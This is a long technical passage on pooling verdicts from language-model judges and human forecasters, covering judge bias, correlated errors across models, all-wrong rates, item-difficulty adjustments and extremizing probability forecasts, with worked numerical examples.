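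If the forms are not equally good, the estimate of c includes the difference in quality. *RATE* (2024) documents a related problem with reward models, which score text to train other models. It uses a language model to rewrite a text with one feature changed, but the rewriting also fixes typos. In one example, a text that began with a vowel scored −7.6, and a rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6. The score stayed at −5.6 when that rewrite was itself rewritten to begin with a vowel, so the initial letter does not seem to explain the increase. *RATE* therefore compares rewrites with rewrites of rewrites, so that both texts have had their typos fixed.

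A second assumption, that the judge responds to the added clauses as it does to elaboration in ordinary answers, is doubtful. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate form in every pair with equal content, but penalised answers padded with obvious filler. A value of c measured with one kind of padding may therefore be wrong for another.

### Checked items

If the bias is constant, one checked item would be enough to measure it. For example, if the true value is 50 and the reports centre on 60, the bias is +10. A bias that varies between items requires more checks. Xu and colleagues propose applying a correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

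In an experiment on 60 pools, with the trusted comparisons drawn 100 times for each, the test approved a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions when it used five comparisons. With ten or more it never did, though 60 pools are too few to rule out a true rate of up to 6%. The test was much worse at approving useful corrections, accepting only 59% of them even with 40 trusted comparisons. Average recall in the pools where the correction was useful was 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the correction had always been applied. The test also does not set the size of the correction, which still comes from the prior.

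Checked items can do more than help decide whether to apply a correction. Mukherjee and Sitaram used human labels to train a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, and it agreed with the human labels on LLMBar 84.6% of the time. The activations evidently contained information about which answer was better that the judges' verdicts did not reflect. Estimators can also combine a few checked items with many unchecked verdicts.

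All these methods assume that the trusted answers are right and that the checked items resemble the rest. Xu and colleagues allow a stronger model to supply the trusted comparisons. If that model shares the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, the test will tend to reject corrections that would have helped. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the second assumption. A judge reads a record of an agent's actions, and its error rates can depend on that record, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. The paper recommends correcting only where the checked items cover the agent being evaluated, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values.

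### Reporters with different biases

If two reporters have different biases, the gap between their answers shows how much the biases differ, but not how large either one is. Suppose one reporter's answers centre on 54 and the other's on 62. If we assume the second reporter's bias is three times the first's, the gap of 8 is twice the smaller bias, so the biases are 4 and 12 and the truth is 50. But if the second bias is actually twice the first, the biases are 8 and 16 and the truth is 46, so the error in the assumed ratio has made our estimate 4 too high.

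If we know only that one reporter errs upward and the other downward, we can infer that the truth lies between their reports. But if both actually err upward, the truth lies below both reports.

We cannot get this knowledge about the biases from the reports, because models can agree closely for different reasons. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reasoned independently, because they saw the same benchmark questions in training, or because they inherited the same habits from related training.

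### Predictions of other reporters' answers

Reporters may know something about how others will answer, and this can reveal that a majority is wrong. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives an example with two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely at the outset. The share of people who see a clue pointing to A is 80% if A is true and 70% if B is true. Someone who sees that clue should give A a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, and vote for A. So if B is true, 70% of people vote for the wrong answer even though they reasoned correctly.

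An analyst who knew that A would get 80% of the vote if A is correct and 70% if B is correct could tell from the result which answer is correct. An analyst who doesn't know these percentages can recover them from people's predictions of the vote. Those who vote for A give it a 53.3% probability of being correct, so they expect it to get 0.533 × 80% + 0.467 × 70% = 75.3% of the vote. Those who vote for B give A a 40% probability, so they expect it to get 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 70% = 74%. Solving these two equations for the two unknown percentages gives 80% and 70%. The "surprisingly popular" rule skips this calculation and picks whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted.

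Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, extend the method to any finite number of possible answers. They ask people for probabilities and for what they expect the average probability to be, and prove that in a large group this identifies the truth under fairly weak conditions. The method still works with biased predictions if the average errors for any two possible answers add up to less than the gap between the average probabilities the group would report if each were true. That gap can be small. In McCoy and Prelec's example, the average probability of A would be 50.7% if A were true and 49.3% if B were true, so prediction errors adding up to 1.3 percentage points could produce the wrong answer.

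The proof also assumes that, given the truth, most people's information is nearly independent of most other people's. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai say this would be a poor assumption for people who all rely on the same few noisy news sources. Language models trained on similar data look much like that case. If every agent reports 60 and expects every other agent to report 60, the predictions add no information beyond the reports.

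### Assumptions about how judges err

An analyst can also assume that errors follow some pattern. Many latent-factor methods start by assuming that reporters err independently given the truth. Shared training makes that assumption hard to defend for language models.

A weaker assumption is that a judge treats all the models it grades alike. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that this is enough to rank models when the only grades are right and wrong, provided the judge is better than chance. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Models that answer correctly 60% and 70% of the time will then pass 70% and 75% of the time. Both pass rates are too high, but their order is correct, and it would be for any judge that treated the models alike and passed correct answers more often than wrong ones.

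With three or more grades, the same assumption can leave the order of two models undetermined. Suppose a judge gives one model 30% ones, 60% twos and 10% threes, and another model 50% ones, 10% twos and 40% threes. If the judge is accurate, the second model is better, averaging 1.9 to the first's 1.8. But the judge might be marking a third of all true twos down to one and grading everything else accurately. The true averages would then be 2.1 for the first model and 1.95 for the second. No amount of grading by this judge would show which is true.

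If a judge is more lenient to some models than to others, even a ranking based on two grades can be wrong. Vossler and colleagues tested how much this matters by allowing increasingly large departures from equal treatment. The rankings barely changed on three of five benchmarks, where the correlation between the original and new order stayed above 0.95, but the correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU Pro. On Omni-MATH, their 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 74% of the time when they allowed for uncertainty about the judges, compared with 37% when the intervals were based only on the scatter of the grades.

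### When only limits on the bias are known

Partial knowledge of a bias gives a range for the truth. If reports centre on 60 and the bias is somewhere between +4 and +12, the truth is between 48 and 56. Subtracting 8, the midpoint, leaves an error of at most 4. More reports locate the centre more precisely but do not narrow the range. If the bias is +15, the truth is 45, which is outside the range.

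For verdicts, the limits apply to a judge's error rates. Suppose a judge flags a share m of all items, catches at least a share a of the truly toxic ones and clears at least a share b of the harmless ones. Then

(m + b − 1)/b ≤ true share ≤ m/a

The upper end occurs when every flag is correct and the judge misses as many toxic items as the limit allows. The lower end occurs when the judge misses no toxic items and raises as many false alarms as the limit allows.

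Chen, Rambachan and Tamer apply this to 1,000 comments that experts had checked, 65% of which were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the comments, catching 79.5% of the toxic ones and clearing 87.1% of the harmless ones. Treating the 79.5% and 87.1% as exact gives an estimated toxic share of 65%. Treating them as lower limits gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7%, and allowing for sampling error in the limits widens it to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

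GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were less accurate and gave wider ranges that contained GPT-4's, so adding them did not narrow the range. Pooling the three models' votes widened it, because a vote count does not record which model cast each vote. An analyst who knew only how many models had flagged each comment and the models' average error rates could conclude only that the share was between 34.8% and 73.1%.

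The limits usually come from checked items. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits to stabilise an estimate when few items have been checked, and finds that overly tight limits introduce bias while very loose ones help little. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which uses limits in statistical tests of language models, warns that if a judge is worse than its assumed limit, the false positive rate can exceed the intended level.

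If the ranges from two judges do not overlap, at least one of the limits must be wrong. But overlapping ranges do not show that the limits are right, because if all the judges raise more false alarms than assumed, their ranges will all be too high and can still overlap.

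## Measurements: how often models make the same mistakes

Researchers cannot determine a shared error from the reports alone, so they measure it on questions with known answers. Some public leaderboards release every model's answer to every question, which lets researchers compare the mistakes of hundreds of models without running any of them.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two such leaderboards. One, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random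 would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, against 12.7% for random choice.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement. Sharing a developer was associated with only 2 points more on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs, and again found correlated errors when they compared the models' ratings with human ones.

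Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Exam writers choose wrong options that look tempting, so two models with nothing in common could often pick the same one. The 60% figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, and does not show how many such questions there were.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers all the questions and adjusts for accuracy, since two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right:

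similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies as the real pair would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, or 0.097 / 0.347 = 0.28.

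Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. They also had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

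Models' errors are also correlated on questions that aren't multiple choice. On rough estimation problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of single estimates from different models, compared with 0.906 for two estimates from the same model. At a correlation of 0.591, an unlimited number of different models would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three forecasts equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

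*The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human range comes from earlier work on other questions. That makes the comparison loose, because the outcomes themselves contribute to the correlation. For example, two forecasters who give every coin toss a probability of 0.5 always miss by the same amount in the same direction, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither has made a mistake.

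### Correlation and error rates

How much a correlation matters depends on how often the models err in the first place. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, they make the same mistake on 14.3% of false claims. Removing the correlation would lower this to 9%. Reducing each model's error rate to 20% while keeping the correlation at 0.25 would lower it to 8%.

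In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied this formula to 15 open-weight models on five datasets. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, an average pair jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims. Independent errors would have produced 9.3 points of that, and the correlation added 4.0. They then used a simple classifier to read verdicts from the models' internal activations, and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. The cross-family pairs had a lower error correlation, 0.26 instead of 0.36, but jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, the cross-family pairs jointly accepted slightly more false claims than the same-family pairs, 8.9% against 8.4%.

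Gorbett and colleagues detected some of these shared errors without an answer key by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could establish that at least 2% to 11% were. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as cases where both models are right.

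### What nine judges are worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured the correlation within a panel of nine judges from seven model families, and the accuracy the panel lost. The judges decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

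The nine judges form 36 pairs, and the average correlation between the errors of a pair was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of reports then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. At the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

That formula describes averages, not majority votes, so Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had voted independently. Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed and, within each group, recorded how often each judge gave each answer for each correct label. Kohli then simulated the vote on each item 10,000 times, drawing the nine votes separately from those frequencies and taking the majority. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8%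 for the best single judge.

On two other collections of sentence pairs, the gaps were 14.0 and 7.6 points, and the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An evaluator would need an answer key to know which judge was best. Unanimous votes were also weaker evidence than they would be if the judges erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the original 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while Kohli puts the figure for independent judges at about 0.02%.

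Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. For this estimate, Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the hundred, as if the annotators were interchangeable. More importantly, the same people supplied the answer key, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. The comparison therefore shows that people depart from the human majority more independently than models do, but not that people share fewer errors about what the sentences mean.

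The answer key is also least reliable where the panel did worst. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of these were in the third of items on which the annotators disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the annotators. Even so, the judges shared a tendency to see contradictions where the annotators did not. This accounted for about half of the 51 errors, although contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

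### How often every model is wrong

Neither voting nor a system that chooses which model to trust can be more accurate than one minus the all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026) measured this rate in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* for a pool of up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Items | All models wrong | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
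|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

On MATH-500, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time. A perfect choice among the 67 answers would have been right 94.8% of the time, a gain of 11.2 points. Such gains are hard to achieve. Chen trained a system to predict which model in a pool of 15 to trust, and it scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model.

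The two science rows use questions from the same source, one with answer options and one without, and guessing explains much of the difference between them. The multiple-choice row covers 52 models. If all of them guessed at random among four options, the chance that every one would miss a given question is about one in three million. An all-wrong rate of zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence that any model in the pool knew the answers, and a system choosing among the models could not recognise a lucky guess.

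The counts are small, as Chen stresses, and sensitive to marking errors. An item with a wrong answer key will usually look like one that every model missed. An earlier version of Chen's automatic grader was off by 26 points on one model's accuracy, and all the answers had to be marked again.

### Why pairwise correlation does not determine the all-wrong rate

Chen proves that with three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong. The table illustrates this with three models, A, B and C, in two pools, each with four equally common kinds of item.

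| Share of items | Wrong in the first pool | Wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | A |
| 25% | A and B | B |
| 25% | A and C | C |
| 25% | B and C | A, B and C |

In both pools, each of the three models is wrong half the time. Any two models are both wrong on 25% of items, which is 0.5 × 0.5, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three are wrong on 0% of items in the first pool and 25% in the second. If the errors were fully independent, the figure would be 12.5%.

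The all-wrong rate does not determine how well voting works either. In the first pool, at least one model gets each item right, yet the majority is wrong on 75% of items. In the second, the majority is wrong on only 25%.

Predicting the all-wrong rate from correlations requires an assumption about how errors combine in larger groups. Chen tried the same Gaussian model as Li and Hai. For MATH-500, the average latent correlation was 0.78, and the predicted all-wrong rate was 2.1%, compared with 5.2% observed. Using a separate correlation for each pair of models raised the prediction only to 2.3%. When Chen mistakenly used the correlation between models' right-or-wrong scores, 0.53, instead of the latent correlation, the prediction fell to 0.16%.

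The Gaussian prediction was accurate for two models, but it increasingly underestimated shared failures as the pool grew. Chen attributes this to a small set of items that every model gets wrong, a pattern that no smooth statistical model fitted to pairs can reproduce. MATH-500 has only 17 such items, so a few faulty answer keys could account for part of the gap.

### Shared difficulty or shared blind spots

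Some questions are harder than others, and that alone makes models' errors coincide. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models err independently within each half, each missing 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones. Each model is wrong on 30% of all questions, so if their errors were uncorrelated overall, both would be wrong on 9%. Instead, both are wrong on 15.3%, which gives an error correlation of 0.30.

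The right remedy depends on why errors coincide. If an item is hard for every model, adding a different model to the pool is unlikely to help. If it is hard only for models trained on similar text, a model trained differently might get it right.

To adjust for difficulty, Kohli measured it by how much human annotators disagreed on each item. This explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap with items split into three groups, and 13.5% with ten. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other connection between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, though, because people can find an item easy that every language model finds hard.

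The alternative is to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, usually with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It predicts the probability of a right answer from the model's estimated ability and the item's estimated difficulty. A common version also estimates how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones. If models still get the same items wrong more often than these probabilities imply, something other than difficulty must connect their errors.

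*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared models using data from 395 models and 27,842 items. The median similarity by Goel and colleagues' measure was 0.498, and the median correlation that remained after adjusting for item difficulty was −0.018. The two figures are on different scales, and only about 4% of model pairs had enough items in common to compare. In a new panel of ten models that all answered the same 1,500 items, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained. Zinner concludes that most of the agreement is consistent with shared difficulty, but warns that the result does not prove independence.

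That warning matters because difficulty estimated this way can hide the shared error it is supposed to expose. If ten identical copies of a model are wrong on the same 30% of items, the fit will label those items extremely hard and the rest extremely easy. These difficulties predict every answer, so no correlation is left, although the copies share all their errors. Even a small negative correlation is to be expected. When the fit matches an item's difficulty to the models' average performance on it, the leftover errors on that item sum to about zero, so if one model did worse than predicted, the others must have done better on average.

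Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed the same effect in real data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They first reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, treating each answer option as a separate item so that the fit could allow for tempting wrong answers. Including item difficulty in the fit greatly reduced the correlations between models and made some slightly negative. They then fitted difficulty using only the OpenAI models on Helm. These models probably share much of their design and training, yet they appeared almost uncorrelated. As Jo and colleagues added models from other developers, the estimated correlation among the OpenAI models rose, because an item that only OpenAI's models missed no longer looked hard for everyone.

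A repeat of the test used 40 random forests, a type of small prediction program, trained to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their errors looked independent when the analysis included only these 40 programs. It showed that the errors were correlated only after other types of program were added, along with 25 artificial ones whose errors were independent by design.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the items can explain away any pattern of errors. One such description lists, for each item, the models that will get it right. Given that list, one model's answer doesn't help predict another's. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance, on grounds other than fit to the data, which differences between items count as difficulty.

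Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the models in Helm are nearly independent or too alike for the data to show their dependence. The Hugging Face models were more varied. When the fit allowed two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters, which tended to match who had built them and did not match subject areas. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some genuine shared error.

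Using human disagreement to adjust for difficulty probably removes too little of the overlap in models' errors, so Kohli's adjustment is weak evidence that difficulty hardly matters. Fitting difficulty to the models' own errors probably removes too much of the overlap, which makes Zinner's near-zero figure weak evidence that models fail independently.

Difficulty alone can greatly increase how often models are wrong together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often three models observing a teammate in the card game Hanabi were all wrong. A statistical model using only their accuracy and the difficulty of each teammate predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Mixing different models did not remove this effect of difficulty.

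### When errors vary between runs

The studies above concern errors that persist across models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a single model's error persists across its own runs. They sampled at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into squared bias, which here includes item-level error, and variance, the random error between runs.

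The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. On the tasks with the longest reasoning, variance accounted for most of the error. This is partly because models reason longer on harder questions. But even on the same question, runs of above-average length had more variable errors than shorter ones, with similar accuracy.

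Increasing model size did not reliably remove the variation. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so variance made up a constant or growing share of the remaining error, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations accumulate over a long chain of steps unless something corrects them.

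This is encouraging for pooling on long tasks. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 runs of o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. But Li and Hai found almost no variation between repeated verdicts from one model in their committee study. The tasks differ, since approving or rejecting a finished answer leaves less room for runs to diverge than solving a long problem does. Hägele and colleagues also varied the worked examples in the prompt between runs of the multiple-choice questions, which adds variation that rerunning the same prompt would not produce.

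A vote can be wrong even when variance makes up a large share of the error. If a model gives one particular wrong answer in 60% of its runs and the right one in the rest, variance makes up 40% of the squared error, but a vote over many runs will almost certainly pick the wrong answer. These results also do not show whether different models have the same remaining bias. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had clear goals, and they expect bias to dominate as a model becomes more capable if developers train it toward a badly specified goal.

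### What correlations cannot show about causes

Fortuna and Bertalanič give three possible sources for the correlations they found between models: knowledge learned from similar text, properties of the items, and errors in the answer key. They could check the answer key. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. The other two explanations remain, and they can't be distinguished using the correlations alone.

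Patterns in models' errors can also come from a trivial habit, such as favoring certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same knowledge. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain letters. When Ali rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions, and it depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

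Knowing which developers made two models does little to predict whether they make the same mistakes. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developer families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zinner grouped models by which items they failed, and the groups matched developer families barely better than chance. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though there is no publicly stated connection between them. Such a close match suggests a common origin, but the answers alone cannot establish one.

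Finding a cause requires changing something and seeing how the errors change. Goel and colleagues note that nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Changing the models' inputs is easier. When Zinner gave a group of models severely conflicting instructions, they failed together 4.3 times as often. Giving current models the same wrong evidence had no clearly measurable effect in a test with 100 items. These experiments test errors caused by the input, so they don't show how many of the errors on ordinary benchmarks come from similar training.

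## Records from human forecasters, polls and climate models

People pooled forecasts long before AI agents did, and researchers can now compare many of those forecasts with what happened. One of the richest records comes from a series of tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Through the Good Judgment Project, thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011.

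### Moving the average away from 0.5

The project's researchers found that the average of many forecasts was usually too close to 0.5. They improved it by extremizing, which means moving a pooled probability further from 0.5. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used the rule

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the pooled probability and a is a number greater than 1. The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Dividing t by 1 − t cancels the denominator and leaves (p/(1 − p))ᵃ, and taking logarithms gives

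new log-odds = a × old log-odds

A forecast of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying this by the square root of 3, about 1.73, gives 1.468, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81. The same factor moves 0.55 to 0.59 and 0.90 to 0.98, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

Baron and colleagues looked for the best value of a in the first year of the tournament, using about 80 questions with two possible outcomes. For each question, they split the forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise.

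| Forecasters and pooling rule | Best factor a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The gains are large for a rule with one adjustable number. They are probably slightly overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose each factor to fit the same questions they scored it on. A related method also averages the forecasts in log-odds. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested a one-parameter rule of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used ways of pooling.

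Extremizing does not always help. In later work, Baron and colleagues found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

### Why averages are too cautious

Some of the caution comes from averaging on the probability scale. Suppose the best available probability is 0.9, and random error puts half the forecasters 2 too high in log-odds and half 2 too low. They report 0.985 and 0.55, and the mean is 0.77. The mean falls below 0.9 because probabilities can't exceed 1, so the upward errors move the forecasts less than the downward errors do. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly 0.9, and the median also avoids this pull toward 0.5.

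Yet the medians in the table also needed extremizing, which puzzled Baron and colleagues. Their explanation is that forecasters hold different pieces of evidence and each allows for what they don't know. Suppose an event initially has even odds, and five people each have one independent piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 0.6. Independent evidence adds up in log-odds, so someone with all five pieces should have log-odds of 5 × 0.405 = 2.03, or a probability of 0.88. But the mean and median forecasts are both 0.6. Each forecaster may be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 60% happen 60% of the time, but the average is still too cautious as a summary of what the group knows.

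If this account is right, better-informed people should need less correction because they are missing less evidence. The table fits this prediction, with a best factor for the median of 1.78 for the more expert half and 2.34 for the rest. But expertise was self-rated, which is a loose measure of how much someone knows.

Underconfident individuals would also produce an average that is too cautious. Baron and colleagues did not assume that people are underconfident, and pointed out that the known biases in human judgement are mostly toward overconfidence. Language models may be underconfident, as in the earlier example of a model that answers 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85.

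The private-information argument for extremizing does not apply to copies of one model that have read the same material. If a calibrated model gives an event a probability of 0.70, a hundred copies that agree with it add no evidence, so 0.70 is still the right answer. Extremizing to 0.81 would raise the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.223. Random variation between the copies can still pull their mean toward 0.5, but averaging in log-odds or taking the median largely fixes that without an extremizing factor. The remaining reason to extremize is that the model's own forecasts may be too close to 0.5, which a developer can check by comparing a single copy's past forecasts with what happened. The private-information argument partly applies to agents that search the web separately, because they may find different evidence.

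### How far to move

A factor fitted to past questions may not suit future ones, so one derived from theory would help. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a pooling rule that does reasonably well however the experts' evidence overlaps. They compared each rule with an ideal forecaster who has seen all the experts' evidence and knows how it fits together. The ideal forecaster has a lower expected squared error than the prior, which is the best estimate before anyone has seen any evidence. A rule's score is the share of this reduction in error it achieves in the worst case.

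No pooling rule can guarantee anything without some restriction on the experts' evidence. Suppose two experts each see a different coin toss and must give the probability that the two match. Each can only answer 0.5, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that each extra piece of evidence is worth less the more one already has. Under a precise version of this condition, picking one of k experts at random guarantees a share of 1/k. For large k, averaging all of them guarantees about 1.866/k, and averaging and then moving away from the prior by a suitable factor guarantees about 2.598/k. With five experts, the three guarantees are 20%, 34% and 41%.

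The factor depends only on the number of experts. It is 1.29 for two and approaches √3 as the number grows. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and three machine-learning models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The mean forecast is 1.33%, 1.67 points below the historical average. For three experts the factor is 1.42, so the rule widens the gap to 2.36 points and forecasts growth of 0.64%.

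Neyman and Roughgarden proved the guarantee for estimates of real-valued quantities under squared error. Their proof does not cover multiplying log-odds by √3, which is an analogy to their result. The factor is also a compromise between opposite cases. If ten experts have equally good and fully independent evidence about the parts of a sum, the plain average achieves 19% of the possible improvement, and a factor of √3 raises this to 32%. If all ten have the same evidence and each already knows the answer, the plain average achieves 100%, and the same factor lowers this to 46%. AI agents with similar training and the same sources are much closer to the second case, in which extremizing makes the pooled estimate worse.

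### When to move the other way

The growth example extremized away from the historical average. Much of the literature on probabilities extremizes away from 0.5 instead, which can move forecasts in the wrong direction. Say it rains on 10% of days in a city, and two forecasters with independent evidence each put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30%. Both have evidence for rain, so someone with all the evidence should go above 30%. In log-odds, each forecaster has moved up by 1.35 from the 10% starting point of −2.20. Adding both movements to the starting point gives 0.50, or a probability of 62%. Doubling the log-odds distance from 0.5 would instead lower the forecast to 16%.

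In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) define extremizing as moving the average forecast further from the base rate, which is how often such events normally happen. They call a move in any other direction anti-extremizing. They show that evidence that all the experts share, but that the person pooling the forecasts has not seen, weakens the case for extremizing and can reverse it.

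In one of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start by considering every default rate equally likely, so after seeing n loans of which d defaulted, an expert forecasts (d + 1)/(n + 2). Each expert sees two past loans. One sees two defaults and forecasts 3/4, and the other sees one default and forecasts 1/2, so the average forecast is 0.625.

- If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted. The right forecast is 4/6, or 0.667, further from the starting point of 0.5 than the average is.
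- If one of the loans was the same for both, they saw only three loans between them. The shared loan must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's did, so the total is two defaults out of three. The right forecast is 3/5, or 0.6, which is closer to 0.5 than the average.

The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so the numbers alone do not show which way to move. The person pooling them has to know how much evidence the experts have in common.

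For a larger group, Lichtendahl and colleagues derive the weights from the correlation between any two experts' information. On a transformed probability scale, the combined weight on equally informed experts follows the formula for the effective number of reports, apart from a further scaling that disappears when all the experts know the same things. Ten experts with independent information get a combined weight of 10, which strongly extremizes the pooled forecast. When the correlation is 1, the combined weight is 1, which leaves their common forecast unchanged.

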